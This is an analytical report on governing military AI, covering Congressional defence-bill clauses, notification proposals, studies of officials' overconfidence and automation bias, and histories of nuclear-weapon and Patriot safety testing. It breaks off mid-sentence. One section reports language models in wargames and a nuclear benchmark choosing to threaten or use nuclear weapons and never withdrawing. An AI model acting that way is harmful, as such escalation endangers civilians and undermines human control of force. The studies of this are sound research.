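The Pentagon's supporters often say that nobody elected Amodei. He replied that a private company can choose what to sell, and that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) likewise describes the conflict as a fairly ordinary disagreement about procurement, in which neither side is inherently wrong. But Amodei's argument is strongest when the customer has alternatives. In February, Claude was the only model cleared for classified work, and Amodei said officers had told him that losing it would set them back six to twelve months or more. That made Anthropic's refusal much closer to a veto than it would have been if the Pentagon had several suppliers. The Pentagon has since turned to other companies, which makes the refusal easier to defend.

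Developers also profit from defence contracts, which gives them a reason to call their models ready. The Pentagon should therefore be more suspicious of a developer that vouches for its product than of one that admits the product is not good enough. Anthropic risked its defence contract when it said Claude could not safely run autonomous weapons. It may have hoped to impress other customers by refusing. Still, Michael Horowitz and Jack Shanahan, who know the Pentagon's side well, agreed with the company about the state of the technology.

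Companies change their policies, too. Anthropic gave up most of its prohibitions in the negotiations, and Google, which had dropped out of Project Maven, was among the suppliers Michael turned to this year. Some changes are sensible, because a limit based on unreliability ought to loosen as models improve. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a company dropped a limit because the model got better or because the customer insisted. Castro warns that if contract pressure can remove safeguards, people will treat them as negotiable.

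The most serious weakness is that a refused customer can go to a competitor. Anthropic's limits may not protect anyone, since the Pentagon can use another company's model for whatever Claude's terms forbid. OpenAI now has its own contract with the Pentagon. Amodei mentions the other suppliers to show that Anthropic is not forcing its views on anyone, but if Claude is more reliable than the model that replaces it, the refusal could even make a dangerous use slightly more dangerous. If other companies see Anthropic lose business over its limits, some may also weaken their own to stay eligible for government work, as Castro fears.

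Anthropic's refusal drew attention to the two uses, an effect that a competitor could not undo. Within four months, senators had drafted rules on both. Amodei had told CBS that Congress should set these limits in the long run, and that Anthropic was drawing a line only "in the meantime".

### What a statute can do that a contract cannot

A law applies to the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model, and it remains in force when a defence secretary leaves or a supplier changes its policy. If Congress forbids a use, that use is no longer lawful, so contracts with the "any lawful use" clause no longer permit it. Hegseth's policy therefore removes the developers' limits but preserves any that Congress adds.

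Castro, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with corporate supporters, concludes that limits on military AI belong "in statute and doctrine", with the developers' technical safeguards kept as a backstop. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation also favours legislation, asking Congress to guarantee that members of the armed forces have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. It supports this request by citing Vice President J.D. Vance's calls to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands.

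Congress's usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act, a bill on defence policy and spending that it passes every year. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain, the act for fiscal 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Later acts built up a set of reporting duties around Directive 3000.09:

- Fiscal 2024: the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and explain why.
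- Fiscal 2025: it must report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
- Fiscal 2026: it must notify the committees in writing within 30 days of waiving the directive's review. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

These duties require the Pentagon to tell Congress what it has done, but they do not limit what it may do. The newest one also does not require a new notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, though Basumallik and colleagues suggest adding that requirement.

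### What the Senate committee approved

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee went beyond reporting and tried to write limits. It approved its version of the fiscal 2027 bill by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of support for the AI clauses, because the same bill authorised $1.14 trillion and banned share buybacks by defence contractors. But the Republican majority had accepted most of the AI text, which began as a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Arms Control Association and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describe the main clauses:

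- Human judgment. The Pentagon must ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's phrase. It must also design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Controls. Operators must be able to monitor a system, stop it and take it over.
- Records. Systems must keep targeting records, and the Pentagon must keep a central store of failure reports.
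- Law. Systems must comply with the law of armed conflict, treaties, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy.
- Review and testing. The directive's senior review becomes law, with criteria for testing.
- Nuclear weapons. No AI or autonomous system may make the decision to launch or detonate one.
- People in the United States. The Pentagon may not use the technology to monitor, track, profile or target them.
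- Skills. The Pentagon must study whether relying on AI erodes the skills of its troops.

The clauses cover both of Anthropic's red lines, but the weapons clause is looser than the company's own line. It forbids lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". A drone that picks its own targets could satisfy that if its commander had exercised enough judgment before launch. Senator Mark Kelly championed the phrase about ultimate responsibility, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The phrase helps establish who answers for a strike but does not require anyone to approve the strike.

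The surveillance clause seems to cover Amodei's example of profiles built from purchased data, at least when the Pentagon builds them. But the Arms Control Association notes that the text is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. The text also does not include a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, a measure Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

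Coons and Reed tried to make "appropriate" more specific. Under the text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026), the defence secretary would have to sort systems into two levels by the consequences of failure. Level 1 systems pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 systems pose a moderate to high risk. A drone carrying spare parts across an empty desert would presumably be at Level 1, and one hunting vehicles near a village at Level 2. This is clearer than the directive, but the Pentagon would decide which systems belong at each level.

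Other lawmakers proposed a firmer rule on July 17, when two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target with a source that is not AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). If an AI program flagged a building as a headquarters, an officer could not confirm the target with a second AI program. This rule addresses automation bias more directly than requiring approval does, because the officer has to find separate evidence. The bill exempts missile defence, so its sponsors were able to specify in advance the exception that Michael had used to argue against fixed limits.

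The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would mostly require the Pentagon to rewrite its own policy within a year. The new policy would need procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and terminate each use of force. It would also extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this extension a "big change". He seems right, since the existing directive does not cover a language model that only ranks targets.

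### The bill in December

The committee's bill moved slowly after June. On July 27, the Senate was still considering a motion to take it up, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on December 8, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

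Some of the surviving provisions concern testing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a Senate section on an alternative way of testing certain programmes, and has others on a testing repository, deputy directors for the operational testing office and the availability of that office's annual reports. It also has a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. The June vote does not show that the clauses on human judgment, targeting records and surveillance survived the same negotiations. Those clauses limit the Pentagon only if the final law includes them.

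### Telling legislators within 72 hours

A legislature that has set a limit still needs to learn when the armed forces might be breaking it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a duty to notify legislators about offensive cyber systems that can act without a person approving each engagement and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools are exempt. Notice would be due within 72 hours after officials authorise the deployment, so legislators might hear before the system acts, while it is running or after it has finished.

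Suppose that at noon on Monday a general authorises a program that will spread by itself through an enemy's power network. The process would run like this:

1. By noon on Thursday, the government notifies a committee with access to secrets. It confirms that it has established internally who deployed the program and which commander is responsible, and that someone has assessed whether the expected harm is proportionate. It also identifies the range of targets and the foreseeable side effects, but need not hand over the underlying evidence.
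2. The committee questions the technical staff who carried out the internal review, in a closed session.
3. The committee publishes its findings, with the secrets removed.
4. If the government fails to notify the committee, a separate duty to report the failure applies.

The questioning is meant to prevent empty paperwork. An official can easily write that a proportionality assessment took place, but it is harder for several reviewers to invent consistent answers about which harms they weighed and who signed the result. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this idea where the evidence is secret. They also acknowledge an older finding in political science that legislators prefer to wait for somebody to raise an alarm because searching for problems takes so much work. They hope a dated notice will serve as the alarm.

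In the United States, the proposal would tighten existing duties. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain sensitive operations, such as a raid to kill or capture a particular person. For offensive cyber operations, it only has to brief the defence committees each quarter. Congress could amend the law on quarterly briefings to require a notice for each deployment. But it would also have to deal with a split in its own oversight, because the intelligence committees oversee covert action by intelligence agencies while the defence committees oversee military cyber operations.

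Most other democracies would need larger changes. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that only the American intelligence committees, if any, could lawfully receive such a notice today. Australia's committee may not review particular operations. Britain's may review one only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. France withholds information about current operations and the instructions behind them, Germany's panel does not oversee the armed forces' cyber units, and India's defence committee has no right to classified briefings. The laws that give several of these bodies access to secrets also keep them away from current operations, apparently as a condition of that access.

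The researchers then had three copies of a language model read the laws separately. The copies' answers matched the researchers' table exactly in only 53% of cells, but in all three sets of answers, only the American committees qualified. This is mild support for that conclusion, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Malik and colleagues suggest Canada as a model for reform. A minister there can block review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. This seems a sensible compromise, since legislators would at least know that a record existed and when they could examine it.

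The historical cases are less persuasive. Malik and colleagues say no legislature reviewed the authorisation of the Russian NotPetya attack, the Chinese Volt Typhoon campaign or Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Few would expect Russian or Chinese legislators to restrain their governments, so only Stuxnet provides much evidence about democracies.

The framework would also need changes before it could cover drones or targeting software. A cyber operation may have one authorisation and one set of targets, but an army might authorise a type of drone once and use it in thousands of strikes. Legislators would learn little about how the drone behaved from a single notice at the start. They would also need reports after use, perhaps drawn from the targeting records and failure reports in the Senate committee's text.

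### Slowness, expertise and secrecy

Amodei said he did not wait for Congress because it "doesn't move fast", and the fiscal 2026 act supports his point. It gave the Pentagon until June 2027, about 18 months after the act became law, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The first assessments of major systems are due in January 2028, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a targeting tool used by 40 officers might escape the required assessment.

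When Kent suggested that Congress would never catch up with a technology moving this fast, Amodei replied that "there's only catching up once", because few issues need a law. This is plausible for rules such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which need not change when a new model comes out. It is much less plausible for test standards, which may be out of date within months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to review them. That would help with outdated rules, but it would also give the Pentagon regular chances to get rid of inconvenient ones.

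Lawmakers also depend heavily on the Pentagon for technical knowledge. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. To develop a policy on the most advanced AI, it used the fiscal 2026 act to create a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials with no staff or budget of its own. The committee was due to exist by April 1, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by June 30. The Senate's new bill would repeal a requirement for the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, to assess missile defence purchases, according to the list of sections in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Lawmakers can decide without engineering expertise that a person must confirm each target, but they need engineers who work for them to find out whether a confirmation screen gives that person a real chance of spotting a mistake.

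Secrecy is harder to overcome, because the Pentagon supplies most of the information that Congress would use to check it. Malik and colleagues recognise that a government could avoid their notification duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it. They would attach the duty to the authorisation itself, which is better, though officials could still argue that a particular system was defensive. Congress can use the budget to punish officials who withhold information. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But a committee can punish withholding only if it knows that something is missing, and members who learn of a problem in a secret briefing cannot tell voters about it.

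These weaknesses are good reasons for Congress to hire more experts and demand better reports, but not for letting a developer or a defence secretary set the basic limits instead. Congress may choose looser limits than Anthropic's supporters would like, because the Senate committee also wants the Pentagon to use more AI.

### The Geneva talks

International bodies could in principle set limits for every army at once. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that bans blinding lasers. Their expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement, a more modest task than negotiating a treaty. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding agreement. Governments that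 want a ban could negotiate it elsewhere, as others did for landmines, but it would bind only the countries that joined, and the states investing most in these weapons have the least reason to join. For now, those states are subject to the general law of war but to no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons.

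## How well defence officials judge uncertain risks

Legislators depend on the Pentagon for most of their facts about weapons, and the case for letting defence officials set the limits on battlefield AI rests partly on what those officials know. But approving a new weapon always involves guesses, such as how often it will mistake a tractor for a tank. To guess well, officials need both knowledge and a fair idea of how far to trust it. Researchers have tested how well defence officials, officers and cadets judge the reliability of their own knowledge, though seldom on questions about AI.

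### Overconfidence among 1,894 officials

The largest test, reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), was a survey of 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. It ran from 2015 to 2023 at NATO's own defence college and at one college each in Canada, Norway and the United States. Nearly three-quarters of the officials were serving military, many at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes more than 90% took part, so the results don't just reflect the keenest students.

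Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

A single answer of this kind is hard to mark, because someone who gives a statement a 90% chance of being true has allowed for being wrong. Researchers therefore take all the statements that people rated at 90% and count how many were true. If about 90 in 100 were, those people are well calibrated, which means their confidence matches how often they are right. Of the statements that Friedman's officials rated at 90%, 57 in 100 were true.

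Suppose an official says she is 90% sure that each of 100 drone designs can tell a truck from a troop carrier, and a commander fields all 100 on her word. About 10 of the designs will fail at this if she is well calibrated, but 43 will if she is as overconfident as the officials Friedman studied.

She would also have scored better by admitting ignorance and answering "50%" every time. Friedman marked answers with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, where true counts as 1, false counts as 0, and lower scores are better. The official's 90% estimates score (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for each design that works and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for each that fails. With 57 successes and 43 failures, she averages about 0.35, whereas always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25. The average official in the study scored 0.28, and 68% of them did worse than 0.25.

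The statements the officials rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better by attaching less certainty to every answer. So an official's opinion that one drone is riskier than another may be well worth having, but her claim to be sure about either drone deserves much less weight.

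Officials were no more reliable when they used words instead of numbers to express certainty. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. This matters because Directive 3000.09 requires only "sufficient" confidence in a weapon.

The officials also tended to believe whichever statement they were given. Friedman asked some of them for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance of the reverse. The two averages should add up to 100% at most. Across 280 such pairs they came to 110%, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine why a claim might be true than why it might be false. The directive has officials verify favourable claims, for instance that a design leaves room for human judgment, so they may make the same error. An easy precaution would be to ask a second group for the chance that the weapon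 falls short, since at least one estimate must be too high if the two add up to more than 100%.

Brief training helped. A randomly chosen group of officials spent about two minutes reading that earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly all of their members would have done better by being more cautious. This group averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for officials who had not read it, and almost all of the improvement came from making less confident claims. But the trained officials still did worse on average than they would have by answering "50%" to every question. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the lesson lasted.

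### Other people are overconfident too

Friedman compared the officials with two other groups. One was the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. The other was 775 online workers who took the same survey that was given to one class at the US National War College.

| Stated chance | True, among officials | True, in the Good Judgment Project | True, among online workers |
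|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The forecasters look much better, but they answered different questions, and a survey full of surprising facts would make anyone look overconfident. The comparison with the online workers is fairer, and it suggests that a career in national security does little to improve calibration on questions about world affairs, at least when people answer quickly.

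Professional analysts writing real forecasts have a better but mixed record. Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates and found that they were overconfident at first but improved over the years. A third study, of 99 forecasts by American analysts, found poor calibration overall. These analysts had time and colleagues to check their reasoning, so it seems that an institution can correct its members' first guesses but doesn't always do so.

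### Taking advice from a machine

An officer who uses AI also has to know when to overrule it. Michael Horowitz has studied this with Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person went through ten rounds:

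1. The participant looks at an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decides from its wings and tail whether it is friendly or hostile.
2. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offers an opinion, which is wrong about half the time. The participant learns either that this adviser has had extensive testing or that the testing is still going on.
3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it.

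People with the least AI background changed their answers after advice from the AI about 20% of the time, compared with 25% of the time for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people trust AI without teaching them its limits. If officers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make them more likely to follow its advice, before further training made them less likely to. But changing an answer is sensible when the advice is good, so these rates measure how much people relied on the AI more than how often it misled them.

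A newer study measured the errors directly in future officers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could catch the AI's mistakes, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. The estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2% when counting only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusting for age, sex, AI background and skill at the task.

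Both groups did far better than the participants in the experiment that the rights groups cited, where 39 in 40 went wrong, so automation bias evidently varies widely with the task.

The cadets also paid attention to testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not, while the young members of the public made almost no distinction. It is sensible to rely more on a tested adviser, but this also means that a false or careless "tested" label would mislead the cadets more than the public.

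Defence officials were no better than the public at accepting good advice. Both groups turned it down in about 45% of trials. Some may have been sure of their own answer, but refusing good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

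It is less clear why the cadets did better. They took the test three years after the public did, and much of the world had started using chatbots in between. They earned a little course credit for taking part, and got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, made the difference. But in their analysis, AI background had no significant effect after they controlled for which group a person belonged to, which fits poorly with that explanation. The result doesn't support the earlier curve either, although they did not test for a curve this time.

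The result may also overstate how well officers would do in real operations. The cadets' adviser was wrong half the time, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is nearly always right. An officer whose software has been correct 500 times in a row will find it much harder to stay alert than the cadets did, and the difficulty will grow as models improve.

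A bad approval is not always the operator's fault, because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, an army can adopt procedures that require operators to trust a program more than it deserves. They think the first reports of Israeli soldiers approving AI-selected targets in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the program reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, training the soldiers better would have changed little, because their commanders had already made the important decision.

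### How much accuracy matters to officers

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, has asked senior officers what makes them trust an AI system. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports a survey from October 2023 at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer rated nine imaginary systems whose features varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was:

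- 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise;
- 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when it was fully autonomous;
- 0.67 under international regulation and 0.66 under American regulation, with clearly less trust when there was no regulation;
- 0.47 when the system caused the most civilian deaths.

Civilian deaths had the largest effect, which suggests that commanders care about more than faults that endanger their own side. But one officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. His experience of war may help him estimate both numbers, but it doesn't establish whether one civilian casualty per soldier saved is the right ratio.

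The officers, who would have to follow the rules, trusted regulated AI more, even when it was expected to do more for the mission. The survey had no question on whether they wanted outside inspectors.

The survey covered nearly 100 officers, and Lushenko (2024) says in *Trust but verify* that they do not represent the whole military. He also surveyed nearly 500 students in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at ordinary universities. The students were more willing than the senior officers to work with less accurate AI, particularly when it contributed most to the mission. So the next generation of officers might be careful about a single piece of advice, as the West Point cadets were, but still rather tolerant of a weapon that makes mistakes.

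Trust is also only an attitude. According to the headline of an article by Lushenko (2023), American officers may approve AI-enhanced technologies for use without trusting them.

A wargame offers some evidence of how experts decide. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds into 48 teams to advise the US president in a crisis near Taiwan. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American carrier group, and its commander wants to switch on a new AI defence system that can fire by itself. Some teams read that the system assesses threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others read 95–99%. Teams also read that the crew had either basic or thorough training.

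Neither fact made a statistically significant difference to what the teams recommended. This is fairly weak evidence that experts ignore accuracy, because each version of the system went to only about half of the 48 teams, and so small a study could easily miss an effect as modest as the one in Lushenko's survey. The president's first priority in the game was also to protect American lives, which may have made some teams accept a high error rate against Chinese boats. The result is still a good reason to repeat the experiment with more teams, because it would be alarming if experts ignored the difference between a system that might misjudge 30 boats in 100 and one that might misjudge only 1.

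### Language models as a second opinion

An armed force might hope that a language model could correct any mistakes people make in judging these risks. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models play the same wargame, though all three are now long out of date (the newest was GPT-4o). For about half of the 21 possible actions, the models chose the action as often as the experts did. But the advisers they simulated hardly ever disagreed, and describing every player as a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference.

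Later models behave differently from earlier ones but are not obviously better advisers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and asked every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the questions. A general would be right to worry about an adviser this inconsistent, but nobody put the same questions to human officials five times, and their answers might also vary.

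Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play opposing leaders in nuclear crises, and reports in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that none of them ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. The models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, according to the university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). A long game offers many chances to make a threat, which could help explain why this figure is so much higher than 8% to 23%. A model with a 15% chance of making a threat at each of 20 turns would make at least one in 96% of games.

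*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract scenarios like these offer limited insight into how real crises escalate. That seems right, and it applies to a model's good behaviour in such games as much as to its bad behaviour. An official who wanted a model's opinion on a weapon would need evidence of how well the model judges weapons.

### From surveys to weapons reviews

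The officials Friedman surveyed answered dozens of questions from memory in a single sitting. Officials who review an autonomous weapon have test results, lawyers, engineers and much more time. They may well be better calibrated than the survey suggests, so it would be unfair to conclude that 43% of the weapons they are 90% sure are sound are in fact faulty.

Working in a group should improve officials' judgment if the members hold different views. Friedman notes that such people can correct each other's errors, while like-minded people can push each other to extremes. The Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons usefully mixes several professions, but all of its members work for the government. An outsider might improve the group's judgment even without knowing more than the other members, because an outsider has less reason to agree with them.

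Friedman's survey seems closer to a battlefield decision than to a review, because his officials relied largely on intuition, as an officer must when he has a possible target on his screen and two minutes to decide. The findings are therefore stronger evidence against leaving the limits to a commander's judgment on the day than against letting officials set them beforehand. Emil Michael is right that nobody can foresee every case, but an overconfident officer is also least likely to be corrected in the cases nobody foresaw.

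None of these studies asked officials to predict how AI systems fail. A tank officer with 20 years' service may be no better than a schoolteacher at guessing whether a drone's software will recognise a tank under snow. The closest test of technical knowledge was a two-question quiz about AI. Both questions were answered correctly by 14% of the West Point cadets, compared with only 25 of the 9,000 people in the original public sample.

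AI developers know the software better, and they may also be better calibrated, because they constantly test their models and soon learn when they were wrong. But Friedman's survey did not include developers as a group, and it gives no reason to assume that they are free of a bias that officials and online workers share. When Dario Amodei says that Claude is too unreliable to steer a weapon, or a competitor says that its own model is ready, the Pentagon should ask how often that company's earlier predictions came true.

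Scoring predictions would be a fairly cheap way to find out who judges the risks of AI weapons well. Before each trial of a weapon, the reviewing officials, the officers who will use it and the developer would each write down the error rate they expect, and someone would check their predictions afterwards. After 50 trials, it would be much clearer whose confidence deserves weight, and on which questions. The idea would meet resistance because, according to Friedman, American intelligence agencies have traditionally opposed systematic scoring of their analysts for fear of exposing them to excessive criticism. The scores would also be useful only if the trials were realistic and the testers reported failures.

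## Whether defence institutions test their own weapons honestly

American defence institutions have often tested their weapons honestly enough to find dangerous faults. Their responses varied widely, because the people who found a fault usually needed someone else's money or permission to fix it. The history of nuclear safety devices, the Patriot air-defence system and the Pentagon's own testing office shows that the response depends heavily on who receives the findings.

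### Preventing accidental nuclear explosions

Sandia National Laboratories, in New Mexico, designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including those that stop a bomb from going off by accident. Eric Schlosser tells the story of its safety engineers in *Command and Control* (2013). One of his main sources was Bob Peurifoy, who led weapons development at Sandia from 1973, so Schlosser may be a little kind to the engineers. But a panel appointed by Congress later agreed with the engineers on the main points.

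In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of its arming steps as it fell. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

Fires worried the engineers even more than crashes, because heat can melt solder and char a circuit board until it conducts electricity in places where it shouldn't. In the early 1970s, Sandia developed a design with a "strong link" and a "weak link". The strong link is a switch that stays open until it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The weak link is a part that the bomb needs in order to explode, but that fails early in a fire. A barrier keeps stray current away from both. As the bomb heats up, the weak link should fail before the strong link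 does, leaving the bomb unable to explode.

In 1968, the Pentagon required that a new nuclear weapon have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident. It has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had involved one weapon that just met the standard, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion across all 32 would have been about 1 in 31,000. Directive 3000.09 contains no comparable figure for autonomous weapons.

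Many of the older bombs did not meet the standard. In November 1974, a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, formally warned the government that the laboratory could not vouch for the safety of older weapons carried by aircraft. He recommended adding the new devices or keeping the weapons off aircraft except in an emergency. The Air Force mostly resisted, because no American bomb had ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident, refitting old bombs would take money from new ones, and an extra safety device might stop a bomb from working in a war.

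These reasons had some merit. A commander of nuclear forces must make sure that a weapon always works when the president orders its use and never explodes otherwise. Exercises constantly test the first duty, but the second may seem to need no attention for decades.

Peurifoy worried especially about the Short-Range Attack Missile, which bombers carried while they waited beside runways, ready to take off. In September 1980, one of these bombers burned for about three hours at a base in North Dakota while a strong wind blew the flames away from its missiles. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert in June 1990, almost 16 years after Fowler's letter. By then, the heads of the weapons laboratories had raised the danger with Congress and the Washington Post had reported it.

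The House Armed Services Committee also asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the whole stockpile. In December 1990, they reported that only a little more than half of the weapons had modern safety devices. They recommended fitting the devices to every weapon, and giving all weapons carried by aircraft a conventional explosive that is much harder to set off by accident and plutonium cores that could withstand a fire. They were also concerned about the Navy's newest Trident warhead, because its designers had chosen a more sensitive explosive to save weight and had placed the warheads close to rocket fuel that could itself detonate.

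The Drell panel suggests that independent reviewers need technical expertise. Its members answered to Congress, had no programme to protect, and knew the subject. Foster had directed one of the weapons laboratories and then run the Pentagon's research office. The panel members understood the engineering well enough to tell that Sandia's engineers were right.

Coded locks reached the bombs much faster than Sandia's fire-safety devices did. In the late 1950s, allied aircraft in Europe carried American nuclear bombs, and the main obstacle to an unauthorised attack was often an American sentry. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, saw such a sentry on a tour of NATO bases in late 1960 and took the problem to Sandia, which was developing a switch that would open only with the right code. Some commanders objected that a lock might jam, or that the code might not reach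 them after an attack had destroyed their headquarters. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe anyway. It probably helped that the locks gave the president more control, whereas the fire-safety devices mostly added to the Air Force's costs.

Even an order from the president may not determine what the lower ranks do. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman missiles, said that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, the required locks were installed but for years did not secure the missiles.

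### Patriot's automatic mode

The Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, and a country under nuclear attack will accept many mistakes, but Patriot had to work in much busier skies.

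Hawley and his colleagues studied Patriot before its introduction in 1984, and their work suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable for use against aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. The Army agreed at first and told crews not to use the mode. But when Iraq fired Scud missiles in the Gulf War of 1991, crews had too little time to direct each shot by hand, so they switched to automatic. Patriot's success against the Scuds is disputed, but the Army was very pleased with its performance and began to trust the automatic mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

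Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that this would end badly, and he argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them. The Army then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. Some later operational tests produced the kinds of mistakes he had predicted, and the Army did not act on those either.

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Commanders then added a human approval step. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. About ten days later, this arrangement failed as follows:

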